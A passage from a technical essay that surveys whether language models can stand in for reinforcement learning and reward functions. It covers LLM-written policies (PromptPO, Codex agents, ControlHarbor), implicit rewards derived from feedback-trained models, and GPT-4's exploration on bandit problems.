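Supporters of this view argue that an RL algorithm starts with no knowledge and spends much of its experience discovering what a programmer would take for granted. In the key-and-door grid, a programmer would write "if you have no key, walk to the key" before playing an episode. A program also avoids the delay of calling a large model at every step. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports about 11 microseconds per action for game-playing programs that a language model had written, 77 microseconds for a PPO network, and 1.3 seconds for a language model that chose each action itself.

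### PromptPO step by step

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill call their method Prompted Policy Optimization, or PromptPO. The language model, Gemini 3 Pro, receives Python descriptions of the observations and actions, along with the source code of the reward function. It doesn't receive the transition function, so it has to guess or find out what the actions do. The method then works as follows:

1. The model writes a function that summarises an episode, for example by its lowest, highest and average values of quantities that affect the reward.
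2. It writes ten candidate policies, each a short program that takes an observation and returns an action.
3. Each candidate plays in the environment, and the reward function gives its return.
4. The model receives the candidate with the highest return and writes three or four sentences on how it compares with earlier attempts.
5. These comments and the best policies from all previous rounds go into the next prompt, which asks for new candidates.

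If a program crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. Many RL algorithms work out how much each step contributed to the return, but PromptPO learns only from whole episodes. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suspect that current models would struggle to reason over hundreds or thousands of separate steps.

PromptPO was tested in 19 environments against the best of several RL algorithms in each. Its average return matched or beat RL's in 15 environments. It needed fewer environment steps in 14, and less than a tenth as many in 11. With five candidates per round, the final policies were worse, and with twenty, the method used more steps.

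Three of the 15 were simulations of practical problems, which other researchers have used to study rewards that only approximate the real goal. In the pandemic lockdown simulation, PromptPO needed less than a sixtieth of PPO's steps. In the insulin dosing and traffic merging simulations, it reached a higher return than PPO did within its training budget. But neither method solved two of the 15, both grid worlds, so "level with RL" sometimes means that both failed.

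### Random grid worlds

Those two belong to NoiseWorld, a set of five randomly generated grids that Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill made so that the model couldn't rely on a remembered solution. The agent starts in one corner of a 10×10 grid and has 100 steps to reach the opposite corner. It loses 1 point per step and gains 1,000 for reaching the goal. Numbers on the board mark walls, squares that sometimes hold the agent in place, squares that sometimes send it back to the start, and squares that end the episode with a loss of 1,000. The policy receives the numbers as input, but the prompt doesn't explain them.

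In three of the grids, PromptPO matched the best RL algorithm with its first batch of programs, before any revision, though it still needed the reward to pick out the best program. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill attribute this early success to the variety of programs in the batch.

Some of these programs are planners. They estimate from experience the probability p̂ that a move leads to each possible next square. Before every move, they use these estimates to update a value for each square:

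$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{a} \sum_{s'} \hat{p}(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Repeating this update until the values settle is called value iteration, a planning method that dates from the 1950s. If a sticky square lets the agent leave on one try in five and γ is 1, leaving takes five steps on average, four more than usual. The planner would therefore take a detour that adds only two steps. The prompt specified only that the policy should have a high return, and the model chose value iteration without being told to.

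In the two unsolved grids, the agent gets the 1,000 points for reaching the goal only if it has first visited two special squares in the right order. PromptPO found a near-optimal policy once the researchers added a few lines about these squares to the prompt. They point out that such a hint is easy to give a language model but may be hard to give a standard RL algorithm. PromptPO still used the reward, but the hint supplied information that the reward alone had not made clear.

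The random grids are one of several safeguards against memorisation. Besides redrawing the maze that the model had remembered, the researchers gave it no internet access and used a language model to help search the generated programs for copied solutions. These measures make it unlikely that remembered answers explain the NoiseWorld results. The model still benefits from general knowledge, such as how value iteration works, as intended. Most of the other environments are public, so scores on them are weaker evidence of how well the model would do on unfamiliar tasks.

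### Reading the environment's program

Zhang and colleagues gave their coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, the environment's source code as well as the reward function. The agent wrote a policy, tested it, studied the failures and revised the code, using at most 1,600 episodes per task. Its instructions prohibited training any models.

The finished programs did better than model-free RL, which learns without building a model of the environment, in 15 of 16 tasks. The exception was a battle in the video game StarCraft II between eight marines and nine, where the RL method QMIX won 95% of the time and the programs won 85%. The results were more mixed against RL methods that learn a model of the environment, and DreamerV3 did better in both tasks with a two-legged walking robot. The grid tasks cost about $0.90 each in language model use, and the StarCraft tasks about $17.

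In another StarCraft battle, the program controls three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and five Zealots, which fight at close range. The opponent has one more Zealot. Each unit runs its own copy of the program and sees only what is near it.

A Stalker retreats if an enemy Zealot comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 units during the few steps after the Stalker has fired. It moves away from all the enemies it can see, giving more weight to the closer ones. Otherwise it attacks. A Zealot gives each visible enemy Stalker a score, with every quantity expressed as a fraction:

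$$\text{score} = 0.2 \times \text{health} + 0.1 \times \text{shield} + 2 \times \text{distance}$$

Each Zealot then attacks the enemy with the lowest score, or walks towards that enemy if it is out of range. All five Zealots use the same formula, so they tend to choose the same target even though they don't communicate. The program won all of its validation battles, while QMIX won 6%. A person can read these rules and change the retreat distance, which would be much harder with a neural network.

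Zhang and colleagues also tested the agent on six BabyAI tasks. Its programs succeeded in every test episode, with no demonstrations and no practice in the environment. The best of six learning methods succeeded 65% of the time after training on 2,000 demonstrations per task.

### The same agent without the source code

It would be natural to credit these results to the source code, which an RL algorithm doesn't get to read. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 16 tasks without it. The agent still had a description of each task and its interface, and it still received the rewards and scores from its own test episodes. The averages for the four groups of tasks were:

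| Tasks | Measure | Model-free RL | Agent without source code | Agent with source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battles | Wins | 42.7% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Coordination of simple agents | Return | −69.7 | −36.7 | −36.5 |
| Grid worlds | Success | 28.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Landing and walking | Return | 122.4 | 195.0 | 212.4 |

Even without the code, the agent did better than model-free RL in the same 15 of 16 tasks. The source code raised the score in eight tasks, lowered it in three, and made no difference in five. It helped most with the two-legged walker, where the average return was 236 without the code and 296 with it. In a grid world with four rooms, the program with the code could infer unseen walls from the rule that each inner wall has one opening, so it needed 28 actions per episode instead of 34.

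Reading the source code mattered far more when the agent had to work from old recordings and could not test its programs. In a simulated kitchen, a robot arm has to move four objects, including a microwave door and a kettle, into the right positions. With recordings that contained few complete successes, the programs got all four into position in 3% of episodes without the source code and in 92% with it. Much of the benefit came from reading how the reward was calculated. The recorded reward shows only that some object has reached its target, but the source code contains the test for each object, so the agent could label the recordings correctly.

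In most of the online tasks, a description and some feedback were enough for the agent to succeed, which is evidence against the objection that it wins only because it has access to the rules. But the agent received rewards in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do without them.

### Fine continuous control

PromptPO did worse than RL in four environments, all in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for tasks such as making a one-legged robot hop. The actions there are torques, the turning forces at each joint. PromptPO did well in four Meta-World tasks, where each action moves the robot's gripper a short distance.

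In both cases, the model wrote proportional controllers. Such a controller measures the distance to a target and responds in proportion:

$$a = k\,(x_{\text{target}} - x)$$

With a gain *k* of 10, a gripper 5 cm (0.05 m) from a drawer handle gets a command of 0.5. At 1 cm it gets 0.1, so it slows down as it approaches the handle. A program for opening a drawer can use the handle as its first target and a point further out as its second. A hopping robot has no such obvious target, because the right torque at one joint depends on the position and speed of the whole body and changes within hundredths of a second. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill conclude that language models may have difficulty with fine-grained continuous control.

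One of the four failures, balancing a pole on a cart, doesn't fit this explanation well. A simple formula can solve that task, and Ahmed and colleagues got a perfect score on it with a program written by Claude Opus 4.8. The failure was therefore probably due to the model or the PromptPO procedure rather than to writing the policy as code.

Their method divides the work. The language model writes a list of features φ, such as the robot's lean, its speed and a regular rhythm, and a numerical search finds the weights *W* that turn these features into torques:

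$$a_t = \text{clip}\big(W\,\phi(o_t,t)\big)$$

"Clip" keeps each torque within the permitted range. The search makes small random changes to the weights and uses the resulting returns to decide how to adjust them. A controller of this kind made a simulated two-legged cheetah run 212 metres in 1,000 steps. Ahmed and colleagues also report much weaker results, including a humanoid that ended slightly behind its starting point and earned its return mainly from a bonus for staying alive.

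Zhang and colleagues' programs scored well below other methods on control tasks in which the agent had only recordings to learn from. On the usual scale for these tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The programs averaged 59.9 on MuJoCo locomotion, while the best RL method averaged 80.6. On Adroit, where a simulated hand uses a hammer, opens a door and turns a pen, they averaged 17.4, compared with 34.8 for plain imitation of the recorded actions.

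On the locomotion tasks, the programs fell furthest behind RL when the recordings came from a robot that was still learning. For the hopping robot, the programs scored 25.5 with such data and the best RL method scored 95.0. When the recordings included expert play, the programs scored 105.6 and the best RL method 109.8. One walking program predicted the recorded actions in successful stretches better than a simpler version did, yet it finished behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 test episodes, probably because small errors brought the robot into positions that the recordings didn't cover. The agent could not run the program, so it could not detect this problem.

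Agents do better when they can run their programs. In *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave three Claude models one hour per task to write a controller in a single Python file, with no neural networks. To pass the tests summarised below, a controller had to cover a set distance and earn at least 90% of an RL policy's return.

| Simulated robot | Return of the RL policy | Best return of a written controller | Sessions that passed |
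|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,532 | 3,450 | 1 of 9 |
| Walker | 4,701 | 5,265 | 3 of 9 |
| Humanoid | 5,579 | 6,315 | 3 of 9 |

Written programs can therefore match RL at controlling joint torques, which PromptPO's results had put in doubt. But success is unreliable, and most of these controllers are fragile. All three passing humanoid controllers fell when Wei and colleagues made the motors 20% weaker. When the task required the humanoid to cope with such changes, two of nine sessions produced a controller that did, with a return close to or above the RL policy's. None of the nine produced a controller that could withstand pushes of 100 newtons, while an RL policy trained with pushes and other disturbances stayed up and kept moving in 95% of trials.

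RL policies can be fragile too, and the policies for the hopper and walker also failed some of the tests with altered physics. The evidence suggests that coding agents have gone from mostly failing at fine control to sometimes succeeding, but that RL still does better when the disturbances are severe. All of these tests were in simulation, and the Claude models had more tools than PromptPO gave Gemini 3 Pro, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to newer models.

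### How much of reinforcement learning has gone

For the hopper and walker, most of the passing controllers were linear formulas. The agents found the coefficients by writing a search program that tried many settings and compared their returns. Like RL, this search maximises a reward by trial and error, although no neural network was trained. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill compare PromptPO to REINFORCE, a classic RL algorithm that also learns from whole episodes.

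Weng (2026) calls the general approach "heuristic learning" in *Learning Beyond Gradients*. It has the same loop of states, actions, feedback and updates as RL, but the updates change software instead of a network's weights. On this description, the view drops one kind of training but keeps the optimisation.

Writing the policy as code can still save a practitioner a lot of interaction with the environment, as well as the work of choosing an RL algorithm and its settings. In BabyAI the agent wrote its programs without playing at all, and in the key-and-door grid it needed less than 1% of DreamerV3's steps. Where control is harder, the saving in steps can be small. For the two-legged walker, the agent reached the target in about 530,000 steps, compared with 633,000 for PPO.

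### What would happen with only a sentence

These results are good evidence that many tasks don't need an RL algorithm, but they are little evidence about whether the tasks need a reward function. PromptPO still uses the reward to specify the goal for the model, select the best of ten programs and measure the final result. The only usual use of the reward that it drops is training a network.

The obvious test would give the agent a sentence such as "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal", let it watch its programs play, and withhold the reward code, the returns and the scores. Neither Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill nor Zhang and colleagues ran this test. In the nearest experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the shaped rewards from both the source code and the feedback, leaving only rewards for the final outcome. The programs still succeeded every time in the key-and-door grid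 and landed a spacecraft almost every time. They won every validation battle on three of the four StarCraft maps, while QMIX won none on any map. On the fourth map, where eight marines fight nine, the programs' win rate fell from 85% to 56%.

A designer can therefore often leave out the hardest part of a reward to write, the hints about progress. However, a rule defining success was still present in every case. Even in the BabyAI result without demonstrations, where the agent never received a reward, it could read the code that decides whether an instruction has been carried out.

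*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which part of the objective was stated in words. Coding agents wrote policies for a cooperative cooking game without access to the game's source code. The instructions told them to work well with partners they had never met, but they received scores only from games in which a policy played with a copy of itself. RL agents trained on such scores tend to develop habits that confuse other partners. In one kitchen, RL policies scored 172 with their own copies and 36 with policies from a separate training run. The corresponding scores for policies written by GPT-6 Astra were 198 and 191.

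In all six kitchens, all four language models that Chirra and colleagues tested did better with unfamiliar partners than the four RL methods did. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation. The result suggests that a sentence can supply a goal that the score leaves out. But two copies of one model may write compatible programs because they arrive at similar solutions. Chirra and colleagues found that policies written by different companies' models also worked together, which weakens this explanation without ruling it out. The agents also still had the game's score as a measure of how well they were cooking.

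Ahmed and colleagues gave the model rewards but no description of the goal or of how the environment worked. In the video game Pong, one program moved its paddle to where the ball was and kept arriving late. After seeing a record of the game, the model changed the program to aim for where the ball would be five steps later, and the score rose from −8 to +18 in the next episode. But revisions often performed worse. Across all the Atari games they tested, 72% of episodes scored below the best program found so far, so the method needed a score to choose which version to keep.

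An agent given only a sentence describing the task would need another way to choose between programs. It could watch recordings or write its own tests, and Weng lists tests, logs and videos among the possible sources of feedback. This would probably work in the key-and-door grid, because anyone can see whether the agent is standing on the green square. It would be harder in the insulin task, because "Keep the patient's blood sugar healthy" leaves open how many mildly high readings are as bad as one dangerously low one. The agent would have to settle this before it could rank two programs, and it would then be writing its own reward function, as GPT-4 does in Eureka.

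Instead of writing a reward by hand, a person or a language model can compare situations to produce a learned one. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suspect that PromptPO would work poorly with a learned reward, because a language model can't read or reason about a reward stored in a neural network. The network could still rank finished programs, but the model would lose the description of the goal that it gets from readable reward code, and the sentence would have to supply that description instead.

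## The view that feedback-trained models already contain a reward

According to the last of the five views, a feedback-trained model already contains a way to tell good actions from bad ones. Its developer trained it to maximise rewards, and this changed its probabilities in a way that reveals which actions the rewards favoured. On this view, an airline that deploys the model to handle cancellations doesn't need to write a reward, because the developer has in effect already supplied one.

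Using feedback-trained models this way continues the original purpose of training on human feedback. Lambert writes that the method emerged for problems that are hard to specify, and that its early applications, before chatbots made it famous, were often in control tasks. This approach fits two of the three meanings of "without a reward function", since nobody writes a reward for the new task and no RL takes place on it. It can't fit the strictest meaning, because without earlier training on rewards the model would contain no reward to read.

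### From the penalty to the reward

Feedback training maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known formula for the policy that solves this problem exactly:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z(x)* is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. If one response earns β more reward than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by *e*, about 2.7. Solving for the reward gives

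$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the log-ratio, called the implicit reward, ranks those responses exactly as the reward does.

The term also cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, because the formula uses only differences between rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore trains the language model directly on people's comparisons, by increasing the log-ratio of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. It needs no separate reward model or RL. DPO did at least as well as existing methods, including PPO, on summarisation, dialogue and sentiment control, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

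An agent has to choose many actions before an episode ends, so a score for the whole episode isn't enough. Let *Q\*(s,a)* be the total reward expected after taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on, minus the penalties on later steps. In each state, the best policy maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left[Q^*(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]$$

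At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't increase the sum, which requires the bracket to have the same value for every action. The average of the bracket is then that same value, and this average is by definition the value of the state, *V\*(s)*. Setting the bracket equal to *V\*(s)* and rearranging gives

$$Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

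The left side is the optimal advantage of the action. The right side requires only the probabilities that two models assign to it.

### An example with two actions

Suppose an agent beside a key can pick it up or turn away. The reference model gives these actions probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the trained model gives each 0.5, and β is 0.1.

| Action | Reference model | Trained model | Implicit advantage |
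|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 × log(2.5) = +0.092 |
| Turn away | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 × log(0.625) = −0.047 |

The trained model assigns the two actions equal probability, but comparing its probabilities with the reference model's gives picking up the key a reward 0.139 higher than turning away. The penalty kept the trained model close to the reference model, which usually turned away, so the trained model's probabilities understate how much better picking up the key is.

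A positive score only roughly means that an action is better than the policy's average. The average score under the trained policy is 0.5 × 0.092 − 0.5 × 0.047 = 0.022, which equals β times the divergence between the models, so an action with a score of +0.01 would be slightly worse than average. The average isn't zero because *V\** subtracts the penalty for the current choice and *Q\** does not. A score of zero means that training left the action's probability unchanged.

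### Why random transitions matter

When a model writes a response, each action adds a token, so the next state *s'* is certain. *Q\*(s,a)* is then the immediate reward plus *V\*(s')*, and the identity becomes

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

The right side is the reward plus a change in potential, and adding a change in potential does not alter the best policy. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used this result in *From r to Q* to extend DPO from whole responses to single tokens. When the right side is summed over a complete response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The log-ratio can therefore serve as a reward.

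When transitions are random, the expected value of the next state replaces *V\*(s')*. Suppose a step on ice has an 80% chance of leading to a square worth 1 and a 20% chance of leading to a hole worth 0. The score for this step includes the expected value, 0.8, wherever the step leads, but the score for the next step subtracts the actual value, 1 or 0. The values no longer cancel, and nobody can work them out from the two models' probabilities, so the log-ratio alone isn't enough to recover the reward.

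The advantage is still exact, because it depends on what the agent could expect when it chose. Two agents that take the same sensible step get the same score for it, even if one falls into the hole and the other gets across. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved this general version and named the score "progress advantage". In the paper's setting, randomness enters when a user or a software tool replies to the agent's finished message.

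### Scores for single words

Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 work on tokens gave an early sign that training on whole responses can produce useful scores for their parts. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit reward changed mainly at the false words. This was a qualitative check on a few examples, so it shows that the scores can be informative but not how often they are.

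They also used the trained model's probabilities to search for better summaries. Keeping the five most promising partial summaries at each step raised the win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10–15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. The implicit reward seems useful in a limited search but unreliable under heavy optimization, like the learned rewards that the penalty is meant to guard against.

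### Selecting an agent's best attempt

Oh and colleagues tested the score on agents that use tools and talk to simulated customers. Computing the score requires token probabilities from both the trained model and its reference, which rules out most commercial models. Developers also seldom publish the checkpoint from just before RL, so most of the tests compared a finished open model with its base model, such as Qwen3.5-9B with Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Only the pair from the open Olmo 3 family used a later checkpoint, already trained with DPO, as the reference.

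In the first test, an agent attempted each task eight times, and only the highest-scoring attempt counted. The table gives success rates in percent. "Single attempt" means the model always chose its most probable token.

| Tasks | Model | Single attempt | Average of eight | Selected by score | Any of eight succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (BFCLv4) | Gemma4-4B | 19.0 | 17.5 | 19.0 | 22.0 |
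| | Qwen3.5-9B | 42.5 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
| Shopping (WebShop) | Gemma4-4B | 32.0 | 41.6 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.0 | 26.4 | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| Office, banking and travel (AgentDojo) | Gemma4-4B | 48.5 | 38.8 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 94.8 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| Airline service (τ²-bench) | Gemma4-4B | 34.0 | 34.5 | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 60.0 | 64.8 | 72.0 | 78.0 |

Averaged over the four sets of tasks, selection raised success from 33.1% to 38.8% for Gemma and from 54.7% to 62.1% for Qwen, about half of the possible gain. Reward models trained by other researchers to judge reasoning or conversations barely helped, averaging at most 33.6% for Gemma and 54.9% for Qwen. But all of the practical benefit of selection came from the shopping and airline service tasks. On the other two sets, a single attempt did as well as selection or better, with about an eighth of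 the computation.

An example from the airline tasks suggests why the comparison with a reference helps. An agent correctly looked up a booking and refused to cancel it because the airline's rules didn't allow cancellation. The trained model gave low probabilities to the text of the tool calls, probably because such strings are rare in ordinary language. The reference model gave them even lower probabilities, so the log-ratio was positive.

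### Predicting failure and finding the mistake

The implicit advantage can also warn that an agent is failing. Oh and colleagues measured the chance that a successful episode gets a higher score than a failed one, where guessing gives 0.5. On 50 airline tasks, the implicit advantage got between 0.72 and 0.87 for four agents, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the transcripts and predicted success, got between 0.52 and 0.73. On 114 retail tasks, the implicit advantage got between 0.66 and 0.72, and Claude did better for three of the four agents, reaching up to 0.90.

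The airline figures are imprecise. Qwen3-14B completed only six of the 50 tasks, and the 95% interval for its result is 0.44 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues don't claim a statistically significant improvement in general. Gemma4-4B could also score episodes played by the two larger Qwen models, with results of 0.75 and 0.73, which is more encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor an agent.

A harder test used 184 failed episodes in which annotators had marked the decisive mistake. Oh and colleagues used the lowest-scoring step as their prediction of that mistake. The task was difficult for all methods, but on one of the two parts of the dataset the implicit advantage performed nearly as well as AgenTracer, a model that other researchers had trained specifically to find such mistakes.

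These results depend on the rule for combining thousands of token scores into one number. Oh and colleagues tried 25 rules, such as averaging the tokens in each step and then taking the worst step, and reported the best result for each combination of model and task. That favors the method, because a user with a new task wouldn't know which rule to choose. With one rule for all selection tasks and another for all failure predictions, the method still ranked first of eight for selection but dropped to second for predicting failure, behind the Claude judge. Even these two rules were the ones that had worked best across the same tests.

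### When the reference model is the wrong one

The identity holds for the reference model that the developer used in the penalty. Between a base model and a finished one there is usually instruction tuning as well. The log-ratio then contains two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{final}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{final}}}{\pi_{\text{tuned}}}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}$$

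The first part reflects the rewards, and the second reflects imitation of example responses, including their tone and format. A high score may therefore mean only that an action is written in the style of a chat assistant.

To find out how much this matters, Oh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with RL on two games, so that they knew the true reference. The model made 128 attempts at each of 64 new starting positions, and the score selected one attempt for each position. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the score based on the true reference selected a successful attempt every time. With the base model as the reference, the score beat a random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. Using a blend of the base and final models' weights as the reference recovered about 60% of the difference.

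In FrozenLake, by contrast, where a move went as intended 80% of the time, all three references improved on a random choice by similar amounts, but none came near the best possible result. This fits the derivation, because a score for sensible decisions can't be used to identify lucky attempts. The Sokoban result is the clearest confirmation of the theory, but it comes from a model trained on that game's own reward, so it doesn't show that general feedback training would produce an equally good score for a game the developer never used.

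### Whether the trained model is close to the optimum

The derivation also assumes that training reached the exact optimum. Real training stops when the developer runs out of time or money, or when test scores level off. If the model never tried a useful action during training, no reward could have raised that action's probability directly, and its log-ratio may be near zero even though its true advantage is large. The log-ratio measures what training changed, but it equals the advantage only at the optimum. Oh and colleagues concede that their assumption that training came near the optimum is "barely falsifiable", since outsiders usually don't know the details of a model's training.

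Some popular RL methods have no explicit penalty and instead limit how far an update can change the probability of an action. Oh and colleagues argue that their result also covers these methods, because a model whose probabilities all stay within a small fraction ε of the reference diverges from it by at most about ε²/2. This argument is weaker than the main proof. It shows that the trained model stays close to the reference, which is also true of a model that has learned nothing. A model can also move much further from its starting point over many updates than any single update allows. In the example with the key, the probability of picking it up rose by a factor of 2.5.

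Implicit rewards are also less reliable when wording changes. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and ordinary reward models from the same language models, with the same preferences and loss function. The implicit ones were usually less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one sentence may not raise it for another with the same meaning. But when the subject changed from general instructions to mathematics or code, the implicit models did as well as the ordinary ones or better.

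One possible explanation for their weakness was that such a model has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues ruled this out with a puzzle that involves finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Their model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy but never produced a correct route. A model can therefore accurately score actions that it would hardly ever choose, which is a reason to combine it with another source of action proposals.

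### Whose objective the score recovers

Even a perfect estimate of the implicit advantage would reflect the developer's reward rather than the user's. In one of the text games with hidden rules, the player earns a promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch. Feedback training has presumably made theft less likely in most models, so the implicit advantage would penalize the winning move.

Supporters can reply that developers reward models for following instructions, so the score depends on the task in the prompt. If the prompt states that theft wins the game, the score for stealing may well rise. This reply is convincing for tasks that resemble the developer's training, such as the customer service and shopping tasks that Oh and colleagues tested. It is weaker for a warehouse with unusual costs that neither the prompt nor the developer's reward includes.

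Further training on the task's own reward can make the score fit the task better. On WebShop, using the public version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to select among eight attempts gave a success rate of 35%, compared with an average of 31% across the attempts. Oh and colleagues then trained the model with RL on WebShop, using a reward of 10 for success, 0 for failure and −0.1 for an invalid action. When the score was computed by comparing the model after this training with the model before it, the success rate of the selected attempts rose to 38%. The gain was only three tasks out of 100, and it required a hand-written reward, which the view implies is unnecessary.

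### Models trained only to imitate

The argument from the penalised objective doesn't apply to base models or to models with only instruction tuning, because they have had no feedback training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, offer a separate argument based on inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. They assume that the people who wrote the training text chose their words almost optimally for some unknown reward. They then show that the scores a model computes for possible next tokens solve a standard version of this problem. For a complete response *y*, the recovered reward is

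$$\hat r(x,y)=\alpha\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)+\hat V(x)$$

Here α is a positive constant, and the last term depends only on the prompt. The reward for a response is therefore essentially its log-probability, with no reference model's log-probability subtracted, so text that people often write gets a high reward.

This is a much weaker basis for choosing actions. Rafailov and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a model should learn about a misconception that half of people hold, but should not repeat it in half of its answers. If the misconception is the most probable answer, RL on this reward would make the model repeat it more often. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could amplify such biases. They also prove that the method can improve a model only once, because the improved model is already optimal for the reward it contains.

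Their experiments only partly support the claim about imitation. On RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, their method averaged 70.2%, and the best of the trained reward models they compared it with averaged 70.1%. But they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained on feedback. The better evidence comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model. Training it on its own implicit reward raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%.

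Taking the probabilities from a different model can reduce the risk that a model reinforces its own errors. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) rewarded responses to which a second model assigned high probability. The trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of comparisons with their untrained versions. However, a second model trained on similar text may share many of the first one's misconceptions.

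These experiments concern written answers, where no environment responds to what the model does. For agents, the best available evidence comes from a side test by Oh and colleagues on predicting failure in the airline and retail tasks. When each method used its best way of combining tokens, the average score was 0.695 for the reference model's probabilities alone, 0.679 for the trained model's, and 0.732 for the log-ratio. Since most of the reference models were base models, much of the signal seems to predate feedback training.

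## Whether models explore and learn from what happens

A written instruction can replace a reward only if the model finds out what the instruction leaves out. A model told to "bring the orders to the packing desk", for example, may have to discover that the lift sticks on the second floor. An RL algorithm makes an agent try actions whose results it can't yet predict, then uses the rewards to update its policy. If language models can't do something similar, they will make good decisions only in places they have read about, and it makes sense to have them supply rewards or proposals and leave the learning to RL. There is much less reason to divide the work this way if they can explore and learn from the results.

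### The cost of not exploring

The simplest test of exploration is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines that each pay 1 with a fixed probability unknown to the agent. Pulling one arm doesn't change the others, so the only difficulty is how long to keep trying arms that look worse. The usual measure of failure is regret, the reward an agent misses by not following the best policy from the start. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, define it over *K* episodes as

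$$\text{Regret}(K)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V^{*}(s_1)-V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\Big)\right]$$

Here *V\** is the expected return of the best policy, and the other term is the expected return of the policy the agent used in episode *k*. In a bandit, an episode is a single pull, so each pull adds the difference between the best arm's probability of reward and the chosen arm's.

Suppose arm A gives a reward with probability 0.5 and arm B with probability 0.6. A greedy agent tries each arm once and then always chooses the one with the higher average reward. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, A gives a reward on its first pull and B doesn't. A's average then stays above 0 while B's stays at 0, so the agent never tries B again. Over 1,000 pulls, it chooses A 999 times and has a regret of about 100.

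The agent can also get stuck when neither arm gives a reward at first, which again has probability 0.2. If it breaks ties at random, it stays permanently with whichever arm gives a reward first. This is A, the worse arm, 45% of the time, which raises the chance of getting stuck on A to at least 29%.

More pulls don't correct the mistake, because the agent collects no further evidence about B. A few extra tries of B wouldn't be enough either, because even after about 200 pulls of each arm, the expected difference between their averages is only twice its standard deviation. A good agent therefore has to keep testing an arm that looks slightly worse, but less and less often.

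### GPT-4 and the five buttons

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems. The prompt described the problem and listed the results so far. In the main test, one of five buttons gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4, and the model had 100 presses. The researchers varied five features of the prompt, such as whether it hinted at the need to explore, for a total of 32 prompt designs.

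Only one combination of model and prompt explored well: GPT-4 with the hint, step-by-step reasoning, and a summary of how often it had pressed each button and that button's average reward. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button altogether after the early rounds in more than 60% of 20 longer runs of 500 presses each. When the prompt asked for a probability for each button instead of a single choice, GPT-4 kept pressing all five about equally often and made little use of what it had learned.

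These failures may not show up in a short test. After 100 presses, GPT-4 with the plainest prompt had a higher median reward than Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm. Runs that happened to settle on the best button early had wasted no presses on the others. Over 500 presses, GPT-4 fell well behind. A benchmark that stops early may therefore favour an agent that doesn't explore.

The successful prompt worked less well without the summary. When the researchers replaced the summary with a raw list of past presses, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of 12% of its 200-press runs, compared with 3% with the summary. Averages are easy to calculate for five buttons, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that deciding how to summarise the past is difficult in a complicated environment.

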